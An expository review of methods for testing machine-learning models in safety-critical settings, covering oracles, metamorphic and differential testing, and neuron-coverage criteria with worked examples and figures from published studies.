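# Generic methods for testing machine-learning systems in safety-critical domains

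## What testing means when a program is learned from data

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it ought to do. Engineers rely heavily on it for safety-critical systems such as flight controls, car brakes and infusion pumps, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. They developed their methods for programs that people write line by line. In machine learning, a developer instead supplies examples, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit those examples, and the program's rules exist only in the numbers.

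Most of the research on testing learned programs dates from 2016 or later. Much of it deals with trained models in general rather than with a particular aircraft, car or medical device, though safety is often the stated motivation. Whether this research can supply the evidence that a safety-critical system needs depends first on what a test of a learned program can show.

### Code and weights

A *model* is the product of training: a fixed procedure together with the numbers that training has settled on. In the neural networks that most of this research studies, the basic unit is the neuron. It takes in numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum:

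a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, and the last layer produces the output, which may be a label ("pedestrian") or a quantity such as a steering angle. Training sets the weights and constants by starting from small random values and adjusting them step by step to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers in the training data.

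The code that runs a finished network is short. For each layer, it multiplies, adds and applies the activation function f. In *Testing Machine Learning based Systems*, a review of 70 studies, Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) describe such code as a plain sequence of calls to library functions, which leaves little room for mistakes. The same code can classify handwritten digits with one set of weights and small photographs of clothing with another, so a reader cannot tell from the code which task the network performs.

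*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, locates mistakes in the data, in the learning program (the code a developer writes to build and train the model) and in the framework (the library, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, that supplies the algorithms). The learning program and the framework are ordinary software, so ordinary software tests still work on them. But flawless code can still produce a network that behaves badly because its training images included too few night scenes.

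### Faults, failures and expected errors

Riccio and colleagues take their basic terms from the IEEE glossary. A *fault* is a wrong step, process or data definition in a program. A *failure* occurs when a system or component cannot perform its required functions to the required standard. In hand-written software, a tester can trace a failure, such as a wrong output, to a fault, such as a wrong instruction, and correct it.

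A trained model gets some inputs wrong even when nobody has made a mistake. Its training data is a finite and often noisy sample, and no set of examples fixes the right answer for every input that may follow. Developers therefore hold back part of their data as a test set and report accuracy, the share of the test set that the model labels correctly. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity behind it as

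E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)],

the probability that the model's label h(x) matches the true label c(x) for an input x from the distribution of future data. Accuracy estimates this probability, provided that the test set resembles the future.

A digit classifier with 98% accuracy misreads 200 images in a test set of 10,000. If the requirement was 97%, the classifier has not failed under the IEEE definition, and none of the 200 misread images is evidence of a fault.

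Much of the research still counts each of those 200 as a failure, and Riccio and colleagues object to this. In their example, one wrong steering prediction may make no difference to a drive because the rest of the car compensates for it, or it may start a chain of wrong predictions that ends in a crash. They argue that a system that contains a model should allow for the model's errors, and that the defect worth finding is its inability to do so. This seems right for safety, but it makes the tester's job harder, because somebody has to specify what the whole system must do before any test can count as failed.

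So it matters what a test runs on. Data tests examine the training set or the inputs the system receives in use, and may reveal that the training set contains hardly any examples with snow. Model tests run the model alone and compare its predictions with known answers. System tests run a complete system, such as a car, in simulation or on a road and check it against its requirements. Riccio and colleagues also describe integration tests, which check for problems between components that work well separately, such as a conflict between avoiding a pedestrian and staying in the lane.

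At every level, a test needs an *oracle*, a way to decide whether the output is right. Without one, the test can detect only that the program crashed. A human label is enough for a picture of a digit, but several steering angles may be acceptable, and experts may disagree about the limits.

The tester also has to know when to stop, because running every possible input is infeasible. A 28-by-28 greyscale image, the size of the standard digit pictures, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which makes roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs. A *test adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding when a test set is thorough enough.

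Two training runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random weights. A developer who retrains a model after testing it therefore has a new program, and the old test results only partly apply to it.

### Why code coverage saturates

For hand-written software, the usual adequacy criteria measure *structural coverage*, the share of the program's parts that the tests exercise. Statement coverage of 100% means that the tests have executed every statement at least once. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows why coverage helps, using the example of a program whose bug appears only when the input equals one particular 32-bit number. A random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the bug. But a coverage report shows that no test has reached the lines that run only when the input matches, and the tester can then write one that does.

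A stricter criterion is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance specifies for the most critical software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program brakes when a sensor reports an obstacle and the car is moving. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with motion but no obstacle, and one with an obstacle but no motion. If the programmer had left out the check for motion, the third test would expose the error.

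Coverage of this kind rests on the assumption, stated in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), that inputs that execute the same part of the code are alike, so one test can stand for many. Full coverage never proved a program correct, but it did ensure that the tests ran all of the code.

A neural network runs every image through the same layers and multiplications, whether its answer is right or wrong. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. If no face in the test set has a red nose, the tester will miss the error, and no unexecuted line of code will reveal it.

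Later writers often state as a general fact that a single input can execute all of a network's code, based on a measurement in *DeepXplore*. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs of objects, road scenes, PDF files and Android apps (the last two for detecting malware). They report that one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage for most of the networks. In their detailed experiment, they gave each network ten random inputs and counted the executed lines in the Python code for training and testing it, and all 15 networks reached 100%.

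On the same ten inputs, they computed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input, and got values between 0.3% and 33.1%. They took the gap between code coverage and neuron coverage as evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure. The experiment shows that code coverage cannot distinguish ten arbitrary inputs from a careful test set, but low neuron coverage on those inputs is no evidence that raising it finds more errors.

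Cheng, Diehl and colleagues point out in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) that the saturation result also has a limit, because it depends on the function f. If f is a smooth curve such as the arctangent, the code contains no branch, and one test satisfies MC/DC. Many networks instead use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A programmer can write this as an if-then-else statement for each neuron. The number of possible branch combinations then doubles with every neuron, reaching about a trillion for 40 neurons, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that MC/DC becomes intractable.

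That conclusion is too strong, because the trillion is the number of combinations of branches across the whole network, whereas MC/DC applies to one decision at a time. Each ReLU decision contains a single condition, so it needs one test where the sum is positive and one where it isn't. That makes 80 goals for 40 neurons, though finding an input for each may be hard. If the programmer instead writes the if-then-else once, inside a loop over the neurons, a single image will usually produce a positive sum for some neurons and not for others, which covers the statement completely. Full coverage of the same network can therefore be trivial or difficult to reach depending on how the code is written, and that choice has no bearing on whether the weights are any good.

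In hand-written software, a branch condition marks a distinction that the programmer thought important, such as moving or stationary, so tests that cover the branches also cover the situations the programmer had in mind. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues against applying MC/DC inside a neural network because nobody can prescribe what an individual neuron will represent, and researchers can only try to work it out afterwards. Code coverage is still useful for the software around the network, such as the routines that crop and scale camera images.

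### Methods with no application in view

A *generic method* needs only a model and data. Some require the weights and activations, some require the training set, and some need only inputs and outputs. None requires a list of hazards, a ranking of outcomes by severity, the conditions under which the system may operate, or the requirements it must meet. If a classifier reads a 7 as a 1, a generic method scores the mistake the same whether the classifier is sorting letters or reading the dose on a prescription.

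Generic methods are attractive because many products use neural networks, and a method that works on any network could serve all of them. Convenience also plays a part, since models are easier to obtain than complete systems. Riccio and colleagues found that 74% of the complete systems in their studies were closed-source, while most of the models were publicly available.

In practice, the line between generic methods and others is not sharp. The *DeepXplore* tool is generic by design, but its user can add constraints, such as allowing it to alter an image only by changing the lighting. Such a constraint restricts what an input may look like but contains no information about harm.

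Work on a single application starts with the situations the system may face. The review by Riccio and colleagues describes a driving study by Abdessalem and colleagues in which each test input sets the starting positions of the car, pedestrians and traffic signs, and the thickness of the fog. Studies of this type look for collisions, missed stop signs and broken speed limits.

Riccio and colleagues classed 39 of their 70 studies (56%) as independent of any domain and 21 (30%) as specific to autonomous systems, mostly self-driving cars and driver assistance. The table also gives their counts by level of testing and by the access each method needs.

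| Aspect | Class | Studies (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Any | 39 |
| | Autonomous systems | 21 |
| | Classifiers in general | 4 |
| | Image classifiers | 4 |
| | Other | 2 |
| Level | Model alone | 45 |
| | Whole system | 19 |
| | Data | 5 |
| | Integration | 1 |
| Access | Model internals | 30 |
| | Inputs and outputs only | 29 |
| | Inputs, outputs and training or test data | 11 |

The figure of 39 is generous because it counts studies by where their methods could work in principle, regardless of what they were tried on. It includes the DeepTest paper, whose title names autonomous cars. Still, adding the eight studies on classifiers gives 47 of 70 that name no application. Only 17 studies modelled a system's operating environment, and all 17 concerned driving.

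For their review, Riccio and colleagues ran a database search in February 2019, screened 1,175 candidates, kept 47, and added 23 by following citations. They identified 11 problems that the studies address. Oracles were the most studied, with 13 papers, followed by adequacy criteria with 12. Other problems include realistic inputs, monitoring in use, and retesting after a change. Of the 70 studies, 56 had a purely academic evaluation, three a purely industrial one, five had both and six had none.

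Other reviews from those years define the field differently and include some of the same papers, so adding their totals would not give the size of the field. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (Sherin, Khan and Iqbal, 2019) includes 37 papers. The 144 papers reviewed by Zhang and colleagues include work on security, privacy and fairness. Around 120 of them concern supervised learning, where training data comes with correct answers, and only one concerns testing reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward.

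*Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) covers 90 papers on complete systems in realistic settings. It excludes studies of tasks such as recognising a dog in a stock photograph. The developers in those 90 papers relied on field trials, simulation, expert opinion and checks centred on the model. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2020) compares 83 papers with the properties that IEC 61508-3, an international standard for safety-related software, lists as goals. None of the 83 focused on defence against common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several safeguards at once.

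The fullest count of papers since then covers only coverage-guided testing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers from October 2017 to April 2025 that use some measure of coverage to judge, generate or select tests. Fewer papers appeared in 2021, when studies cast doubt on the existing measures, but the number recovered from 2022.

The datasets and models used to test the methods changed less than the methods themselves. Of the 89 papers, 64 used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and 48 used CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Another dataset, ImageNet, is a much larger set of photographs and was used in 25 papers, while nine used driving images released by the education company Udacity. The most common network was LeNet, a small network that recognises digits, which 50 papers used. Guo and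 colleagues found comparatively little work on transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Most of the evidence for and against generic methods therefore comes from image classifiers whose mistakes could not hurt anyone.

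## Deciding pass or fail without knowing the right answer

Every image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes with a label, so a tester can score a model on them immediately. A tester who generates new images, or collects them from a camera on the road, starts without labels. *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) defines the *oracle problem* as a situation where no oracle exists, or one exists but requires too many resources to use.

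Labels for testing trained models are expensive because people have to write them, and labeling medical scans takes specialists. For some outputs, nobody can state the correct value. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a classifier that puts a photograph in a plainly wrong class with a score of 0.882. Nobody can tell by looking whether a correct program would have computed the same score from the same training data.

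Testers can fall back on very simple inputs whose answers they know, but *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) points out that such inputs may be poor at revealing defects.

### Checking one answer against another

*Metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, compares a program's answers with each other instead of with the truth. It relies on a *metamorphic relation*, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write as an implication. For two inputs it reads

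Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. The tester picks a *source input* x₁, transforms it into a *follow-up input* x₂ so that the two inputs satisfy Rᵢ, and runs the program f on both. The test fails if the outputs do not satisfy Rₒ.

Suppose a programmer computes the sine of x as x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is only the start of an infinite series. For the source input 1.234, the program returns 0.9447. Because sin(π − x) = sin x, the tester uses π − 1.234, or about 1.9076, as the follow-up input, and the program returns 0.9612. The two outputs should be equal, so the program is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing that the sine of 1.234 is 0.9438, but cannot tell from the test which output is wrong (here both are).

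A pass proves much less, because a program that returns twice the sine or always returns zero also satisfies the identity for every x.

The same procedure works for a classifier. Dwarakanath and colleagues tested a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples. Theirs read digits of 8 by 8 pixels, each stored as a list of 64 numbers. They reordered the 64 numbers in the same way in every training and test image, trained the SVM again, and required every test image to keep its class and its score. For two classes, the score of an image x is

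D(x) = α₁y₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₘyₘK(x, xₘ) + b,

where x₁ … xₘ are the training images, each y is a label (+1 or −1), training sets each α and b, and K measures similarity. In the simplest version, K multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. For the short lists (2, 5, 1) and (3, 0, 4) this gives 6 + 0 + 4 = 10. Moving the first number to the end of both lists gives (5, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 3), and the sum is 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 again. Training also uses the images only through K, so a correct program must produce the same scores as before, even though a person would see only noise in the reordered images. Dwarakanath and colleagues allowed a difference of one millionth for rounding.

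This relation does not hold for every design. A convolutional network, a common type for photographs, detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and reordering the pixels arbitrarily destroys those patterns. For this type of network, Dwarakanath and colleagues swapped the colour channels, or rotated or flipped every image, and retrained. They could show that suitably rearranged weights would give the same answers, but not that training would find those weights. They therefore counted only large differences in the results as violations.

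### Faults in the program and errors of the model

A tester might also leave the trained model unchanged, shift a picture of a 7 one pixel to the right, and expect the answer to stay 7. The tester expects this because a user would want it, although no theorem about the training algorithm guarantees it.

Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) distinguish two kinds of metamorphic relation in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*. Some relations are necessary properties of an algorithm, so a violation means the code contains a defect. Others are properties that users would expect, and a violation may or may not indicate a defect.

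Their analysis of the k-nearest-neighbours algorithm shows how easily the two are confused. The algorithm gives a new input the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. Deleting a class that did not win can change the answer, although it seems obvious that it should not. Suppose k is seven and the neighbours are three As, two Bs and two Cs, so A wins. If the tester deletes class C, the next two closest examples replace the Cs. If both are Bs, B now wins by four to three, even though the program is working correctly. When k is one, keeping the same answer is a necessary property, because deleting other classes cannot remove the single nearest example.

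Turning images upside down can serve as either kind of test. If the tester turns every training and test image and retrains the network, the results should hardly change, because training now pairs the turned shapes with their original labels. If the tester turns only one test image, such as a 6, it becomes a 9. A good network will change its answer, so a tester who expects the same answer is wrong.

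If a transformation does not change the right answer but the model's answer changes, at least one of the model's two answers is wrong. Such a violation does not prove that the model is faulty, since a classifier that meets its accuracy requirement will still misclassify some shifted images. The share of violations is therefore closer to a partial measure of error on unlabelled data than to a count of faults.

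A failed test is also harder to act on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that in a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters. Developers can filter the output or reword the instructions, but these changes don't remove the cause.

In a 2018 review of the method, Chen, Kuo and colleagues define metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the target function. Under that definition, the shifted 7 is a proper test only if someone has required the classifier to tolerate shifts. Certification rules call for such requirements in writing.

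### How many planted bugs the early studies caught

In *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), Christian Murphy and colleagues at Columbia University tried metamorphic testing on three machine-learning programs. They described six kinds of change to the data: adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, permuting the order, reversing the order, adding elements and removing elements.

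The program SVM-Light gave different results when its training data was permuted, although in theory the order should not matter. A researcher who knew the program explained that it processes the data in chunks to save time and stops when further improvement becomes small. PAYL, which looks for intrusions in network traffic, had two defects. It raised the wrong type of alert in one case and no alert in another. A third program, MartiRank, ranks devices. It failed when all its data was multiplied by −1, according to lecture slides by Gao, *Presentation of Three Metaphoric Testing papers*. The slides add that the study describes its findings without measurements, so it doesn't show how many bugs the relations would miss.

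Xie and colleagues applied 11 relations to Weka, an open-source machine-learning package, using small random datasets. Weka's nearest-neighbours code violated none of its necessary properties. Its naive Bayes code, which picks the label with the highest estimated probability, violated several. Rounding caused some of these violations, and a formula that adds one to the count of every label caused another. With eight training examples and six possible labels, a label that never occurs in the data still gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. Xie and colleagues list this among the defects, but adding one is a standard statistical correction, so the disagreement is about which formula the program should implement.

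They then tested the relations on *mutants*, which are copies of a program with a deliberate fault. The relations exposed 19 of 24 mutants of the nearest-neighbours code and 20 of 26 of the naive Bayes code. One mutant overwrote a running total instead of adding to it, so the distance between two examples depended only on their last attribute. On the easiest of three kinds of simulated data, this mutant misclassified only 1.55% of held-out examples, against 0.06% for the correct program. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily have accepted it, but six of the 11 relations exposed the bug.

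A larger experiment did not reproduce those detection rates. In *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, Saha and Kanewala (2019) tested the same version of Weka's nearest-neighbours code with the same relations and 709 mutants. The relations detected 105 of the mutants, or 14.8%. Saha and Kanewala think that Xie and colleagues used too narrow a selection of faults. The number of inputs may also have contributed, because Saha and Kanewala ran ten source inputs per relation in the experiment that varied the number of mutants, whereas Xie and colleagues used 300. A program that satisfies all 11 relations may still contain many bugs.

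Dwarakanath and colleagues report that their metamorphic relations caught 20 of 28 mutants (71%). The relations caught all 12 mutants of the SVM program, but these were the same six mutants run under two settings, and all six made the program read the label from the wrong column of a data file. The relations caught eight of the 16 mutants of ResNet, a deep network for classifying photographs. They missed all four that altered the network's architecture or padded the wrong channels, since such a network still trains and behaves consistently.

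The ResNet tests also took a lot of computing time. Results varied from run to run on graphics processors, so the researchers fixed the random seed and used ordinary processors. Even with the training data cut to a tenth, each training run took about ten hours. The whole study used 163 days of computing. Two of the four ResNet relations avoid these long runs because they need no retraining. For example, ResNet rescales each image before classifying it, so doubling every pixel value must not change the answer.

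### Language models and false alarms

A language model's output is harder to check than a class label because a question can have many acceptable answers. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. A typical relation requires a model to give the same answer when its input is paraphrased. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging sentiment, identifying how two things are related, and deciding whether one statement follows from another.

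On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2. The researchers then read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults and about 38% to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their testing tool, gives a range from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

Many false alarms came from edits that changed too much. One edit, meant to introduce a spelling mistake, turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing outputs with a similarity score from another model. A language model asked how Charles I and Charles II are related may answer "son" one time and "successor" the next, and the test fails even though both answers are correct.

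The relations also missed many errors. Cho and colleagues used labelled datasets, so they could check the source answers. In about 27% of tests, the source answer was wrong but the relation held, often because the follow-up answer was wrong in a similar way. The difficulty of matching free text inflates this figure. But the relations also missed most errors on the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, where the only answers are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". The source answer was wrong in about 29% of tests on this task, and only about a fifth of the tests with wrong source answers violated the relation.

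In another 11% of all tests, the source answer was right but the relation failed. Cho and colleagues present these failures as faults that the labels don't reveal, but given the false-alarm rate, some are probably not faults.

Much stronger models have since replaced the three in the study, so its 18% figure is out of date. The false alarms may persist, because a bad edit causes one whichever model is answering. If a newer model makes fewer real errors but the edits don't improve, a larger share of the violations will be false.

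Most of the 191 relations require the output to stay the same, and a model that always gives the same answer passes every such test. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* therefore adds edits that should change the answer, such as reversing a comparison in an arithmetic problem. These can expose a model that repeats a memorised result despite the change.

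### Who supplies the relations

The relations for an SVM come from its mathematics, and anyone testing an SVM can reuse them, but relations about what a model should do must come from people who know the task. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* assigns the job of defining these relations to the end-users, working with the testers or developers.

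Knowledge of the subject can reveal errors that an accuracy score does not. *From Principles to Practice* reports tests of a model that maps crops from satellite images, using four relations from the science of vegetation and 5,000 pairs of inputs for each. The model scored well on the usual measure of accuracy, but in 47.2% of cases it violated the relation for how its output should vary with a standard index of green vegetation. The developers then applied a fixed rule to the model's output, which prevents the violation but does not show that the model has learned anything about vegetation.

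The same edit can leave the right answer unchanged in one task and change it in another. Cho and colleagues give the example of replacing a word with a synonym. "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" have the same answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise the correct sentiment score.

A generic tool can mirror or shift any image, but its user must know the application to decide whether the right answer stays the same. Mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, but mirroring a "keep left" road sign turns it into "keep right". Shifting a picture of a digit sideways doesn't change which digit it shows, unless the shift is large enough to push the digit out of the frame. For a self-driving car, even a small shift can matter, because a car whose camera sees the lane further to the left may need to steer differently.

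In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used a language model to write metamorphic relations and test code for ordinary software. One relation for YAML, a text format common in configuration files, looked valid but did not hold for a particular way of writing blocks of text, so it raised false alarms. The researchers gave ChatGPT the cause and an example and asked it to repair the test. The repair mostly covered cases like the example, and other false alarms remained.

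### Comparing several models

In *differential testing*, the tester gives the same input to several programs that do the same job and treats any disagreement between their outputs as a suspected failure. The tester doesn't need to know how the outputs for different inputs should be related.

Comparing several implementations of the same algorithm works well for finding bugs in code. Zhang and colleagues note that bugs in machine-learning frameworks may cause neither crashes nor slowdowns, and that some researchers have looked for them this way. If randomness in training doesn't affect the results, the implementations' outputs should agree up to rounding. A larger difference means that at least one implementation is wrong.

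Two trained models need not agree, even if both meet their requirements. But when an input has exactly one right answer, a disagreement still means that at least one model has made an error. For models A and B it follows that

Pr[A and B disagree] ≤ Pr[A is wrong] + Pr[B is wrong].

If two models disagree on 4% of inputs, the tester knows without any labels that their error rates add up to at least 4%. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the errors, because both models can give the same wrong answer. For outputs such as steering angles, the tester must also decide how large a difference counts as disagreement.

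The second model has to be about as good as the first. Suppose the first model misreads 100 of 10,000 images and the second misreads 1,000. They then disagree on at least 900 images that the first model read correctly, and the tester must look through all of these to find at most 100 errors by the first model.

Suppose that A and B each misread 200 of the 10,000 images. If their errors were statistically independent, both would misread only about four images, and checking the disagreements would reveal nearly all of A's errors. If instead they give the same wrong label to 100 images, the tester finds only half of A's errors.

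There is good reason to expect separately built systems to share errors. Xie and colleagues warn that separate implementations may come from the same developers, or from groups prone to the same types of mistakes, and cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson on separately written versions of a program. Trained models can also share training data. The DeepXplore tool treats disagreement between networks as a sign of error, so it can miss errors the networks share. If networks trained on the same photographs all mistake the red-nosed face for a car, the test passes.

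## Counting which neurons a test set activates

An oracle decides whether a single test passes, but a tester also has to know whether the tests run so far are enough. Code coverage cannot show this for a neural network because it reaches 100% almost immediately, so most researchers turned to criteria based on neuron activations. These criteria require access to the network's internals but not labels, so a tester can compute them for any set of images.

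A network with two inputs and three neurons is enough to show how they work:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Here h₁ is positive when the first input is larger, h₂ when the second is larger, and h₃ when the two add up to more than 1. Each is zero otherwise.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017. For a set of neurons N, a test set T and a threshold t, it is

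NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : a(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where a(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and the bars count the members of a set. (Their printed formula has "for all" inputs, but their explanation and experiments use "at least one".) *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the measure as an adaptation of statement coverage, with a neuron in place of a statement.

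With a threshold of 0, the input (1, 0) activates only h₁, so coverage is 1/3. Adding (0, 1) activates h₂ and raises coverage to 2/3. Adding (1, 1) activates h₃, so these three inputs are enough for full neuron coverage.

The measure is based on the idea that each neuron tends to detect a particular feature, so a neuron that stays inactive suggests something the tests have not tried. As evidence, Pei and colleagues compared 200 pairs of handwritten digits on a network with 268 neurons. Each digit activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits. Activations therefore reflect the class of an image. But a tester can already find a missing digit by checking the labels, and the experiment does not show that activations reveal gaps the labels would miss.

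The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit networks, and a higher threshold can only lower these figures. Because the scale of activations differs between layers, Pei and colleagues rescaled them in some networks. For each input, they subtracted the layer's lowest activation from every activation in the layer, then divided by the difference between the highest and lowest. The layer's most active neuron always gets the value 1, however weak its response. In the small network, the input (0.6, 0.6) produces activations of 0, 0 and 0.2, which rescaling turns into 0, 0 and 1, so h₃ passes a threshold of 0.75 only after rescaling.

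### Sections, boundaries and the most active neurons

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed five finer measures. Three of them start by running the training data through the network and recording the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, lowₙ and highₙ. *K-multisection coverage* divides the range between them into k equal sections:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

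*Boundary coverage* and *strong activation coverage* count activations outside the training range. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and L the set that some test pushes below lowₙ, then

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|) and SNAC(T) = |U| / |N|.

Suppose the training range of each neuron in the small network is 0 to 1, and k is 2. The table shows how the scores change as the tester adds inputs from top to bottom.

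| Input added | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Neuron coverage | Two-section coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 3/6 | 0/6 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0/6 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 3/3 | 6/6 | 0/6 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1 | 3/3 | 6/6 | 1/6 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0, 0, 0.2 | 3/3 | 6/6 | 1/6 |

The input (2, 0) raises h₁ above its training range and reaches one of the six boundary regions. Three of the others are unreachable because ReLU never outputs a negative number.

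The last input, (0.6, 0.6), changes none of the scores because each of its three activations falls in a section that an earlier input already reached. Yet the nearest earlier test, (1, 1), is more than half a unit away. If the network gave a wrong answer at (0.6, 0.6), a tester who relied on these scores would have no reason to look there. Requiring tests to cover every combination of active and inactive neurons would not help either, because (1, 1) produces the same combination.

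A larger k separates the two inputs, but the score depends heavily on k. On LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network, Ma and colleagues found that the MNIST test images covered 68.5% of the sections with k at 1,000 and 37.2% with k at 10,000. The size of the test set also limits the score, because each image reaches at most one section per neuron. With k at 10,000, 5,000 images can cover at most 50% of the sections. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs at this setting and got 22.8% on ResNet-50 and 13.5% on VGG-19, both large networks.

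Boundary coverage is just as sensitive to where the boundary lies. The MNIST test images reached 9.1% of the boundary regions of LeNet-4. When Ma and colleagues moved each boundary outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's activations, coverage fell to 0.3%. Test data that resembles the training data rarely pushes activations outside the range seen in training, so a high score requires unusual inputs, which may fall outside the task.

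The other two measures rank the neurons within each layer. *Top-k coverage* is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. *Top-k patterns* is the number of different combinations of these most active neurons across all layers. In the small network with k = 1, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) reach full top-k coverage and produce three patterns. On both ImageNet networks, the 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns with k = 1, so the number of patterns in networks of this size is little more than a count of the images.

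### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

A few training images can be enough for full neuron coverage, so Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) wanted a stricter criterion. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, they adapted MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. They treated every neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions.

They give a neuron a positive sign if the sum that enters its ReLU is zero or more, and a negative sign otherwise. Under *sign-sign coverage*, two test inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if they meet three requirements:

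- the earlier neuron has a different sign on the two inputs;
- every other neuron in its layer keeps the same sign;
- the later neuron has a different sign on the two inputs.

The score is the share of all such neuron pairs that the test set covers. Two layers of 100 neurons each give 10,000 pairs to cover, while neuron coverage has 200 goals. Full sign-sign coverage also guarantees that every neuron in the later layers has a positive sign at least once.

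Sun and colleagues added three variants in which a large change in value replaces the change of sign in the earlier neuron, the later neuron or both. The tester has to define "large". In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to grow at least twofold in one variant and at least fivefold in another, and they call these choices experimental.

Keeping a neuron's sign fixed is a weaker requirement than keeping a condition fixed in a program, as one of their own examples shows. A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up the outputs of three earlier neurons, A, B and C, with weights 2, −7 and 1. On the first input, A, B and C output 0.4, 0 and 0, so the sum is 0.8. On the second, they output 0, 2 and 0, so the sum is −14. Only A changes sign, because B's zero on the first input already counts as positive. The pair formed by A and the later neuron counts as covered,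 since A has supposedly changed the later neuron's sign independently. But the −14 comes entirely from B. If only A had switched off, the sum would have been 0, and the later neuron would have kept its positive sign.

Some goals are also nearly impossible to meet. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ depend on opposite sums, so when one changes sign, the other normally does too. To change the sign of only one, a tester must use an input exactly on the line x₁ = x₂.

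Sun and colleagues generated tests that reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage on ten small digit-recognition networks. Coverage is harder to compute for larger networks because the computation compares tests in pairs. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Antidote or Placebo?* that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tests and the square of the number of neurons. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left the criterion out of its main experiments because of the computation required and tried it only in a small one.

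### What counts as a neuron

Coverage percentages from different papers may not be comparable, even when the network has the same name. Ma and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in ResNet-50 for ImageNet, while Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, count 27,560. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and other layers only rescale or combine numbers. Researchers have to decide which of the resulting values to count as neurons, and the coverage percentage is calculated out of that total.

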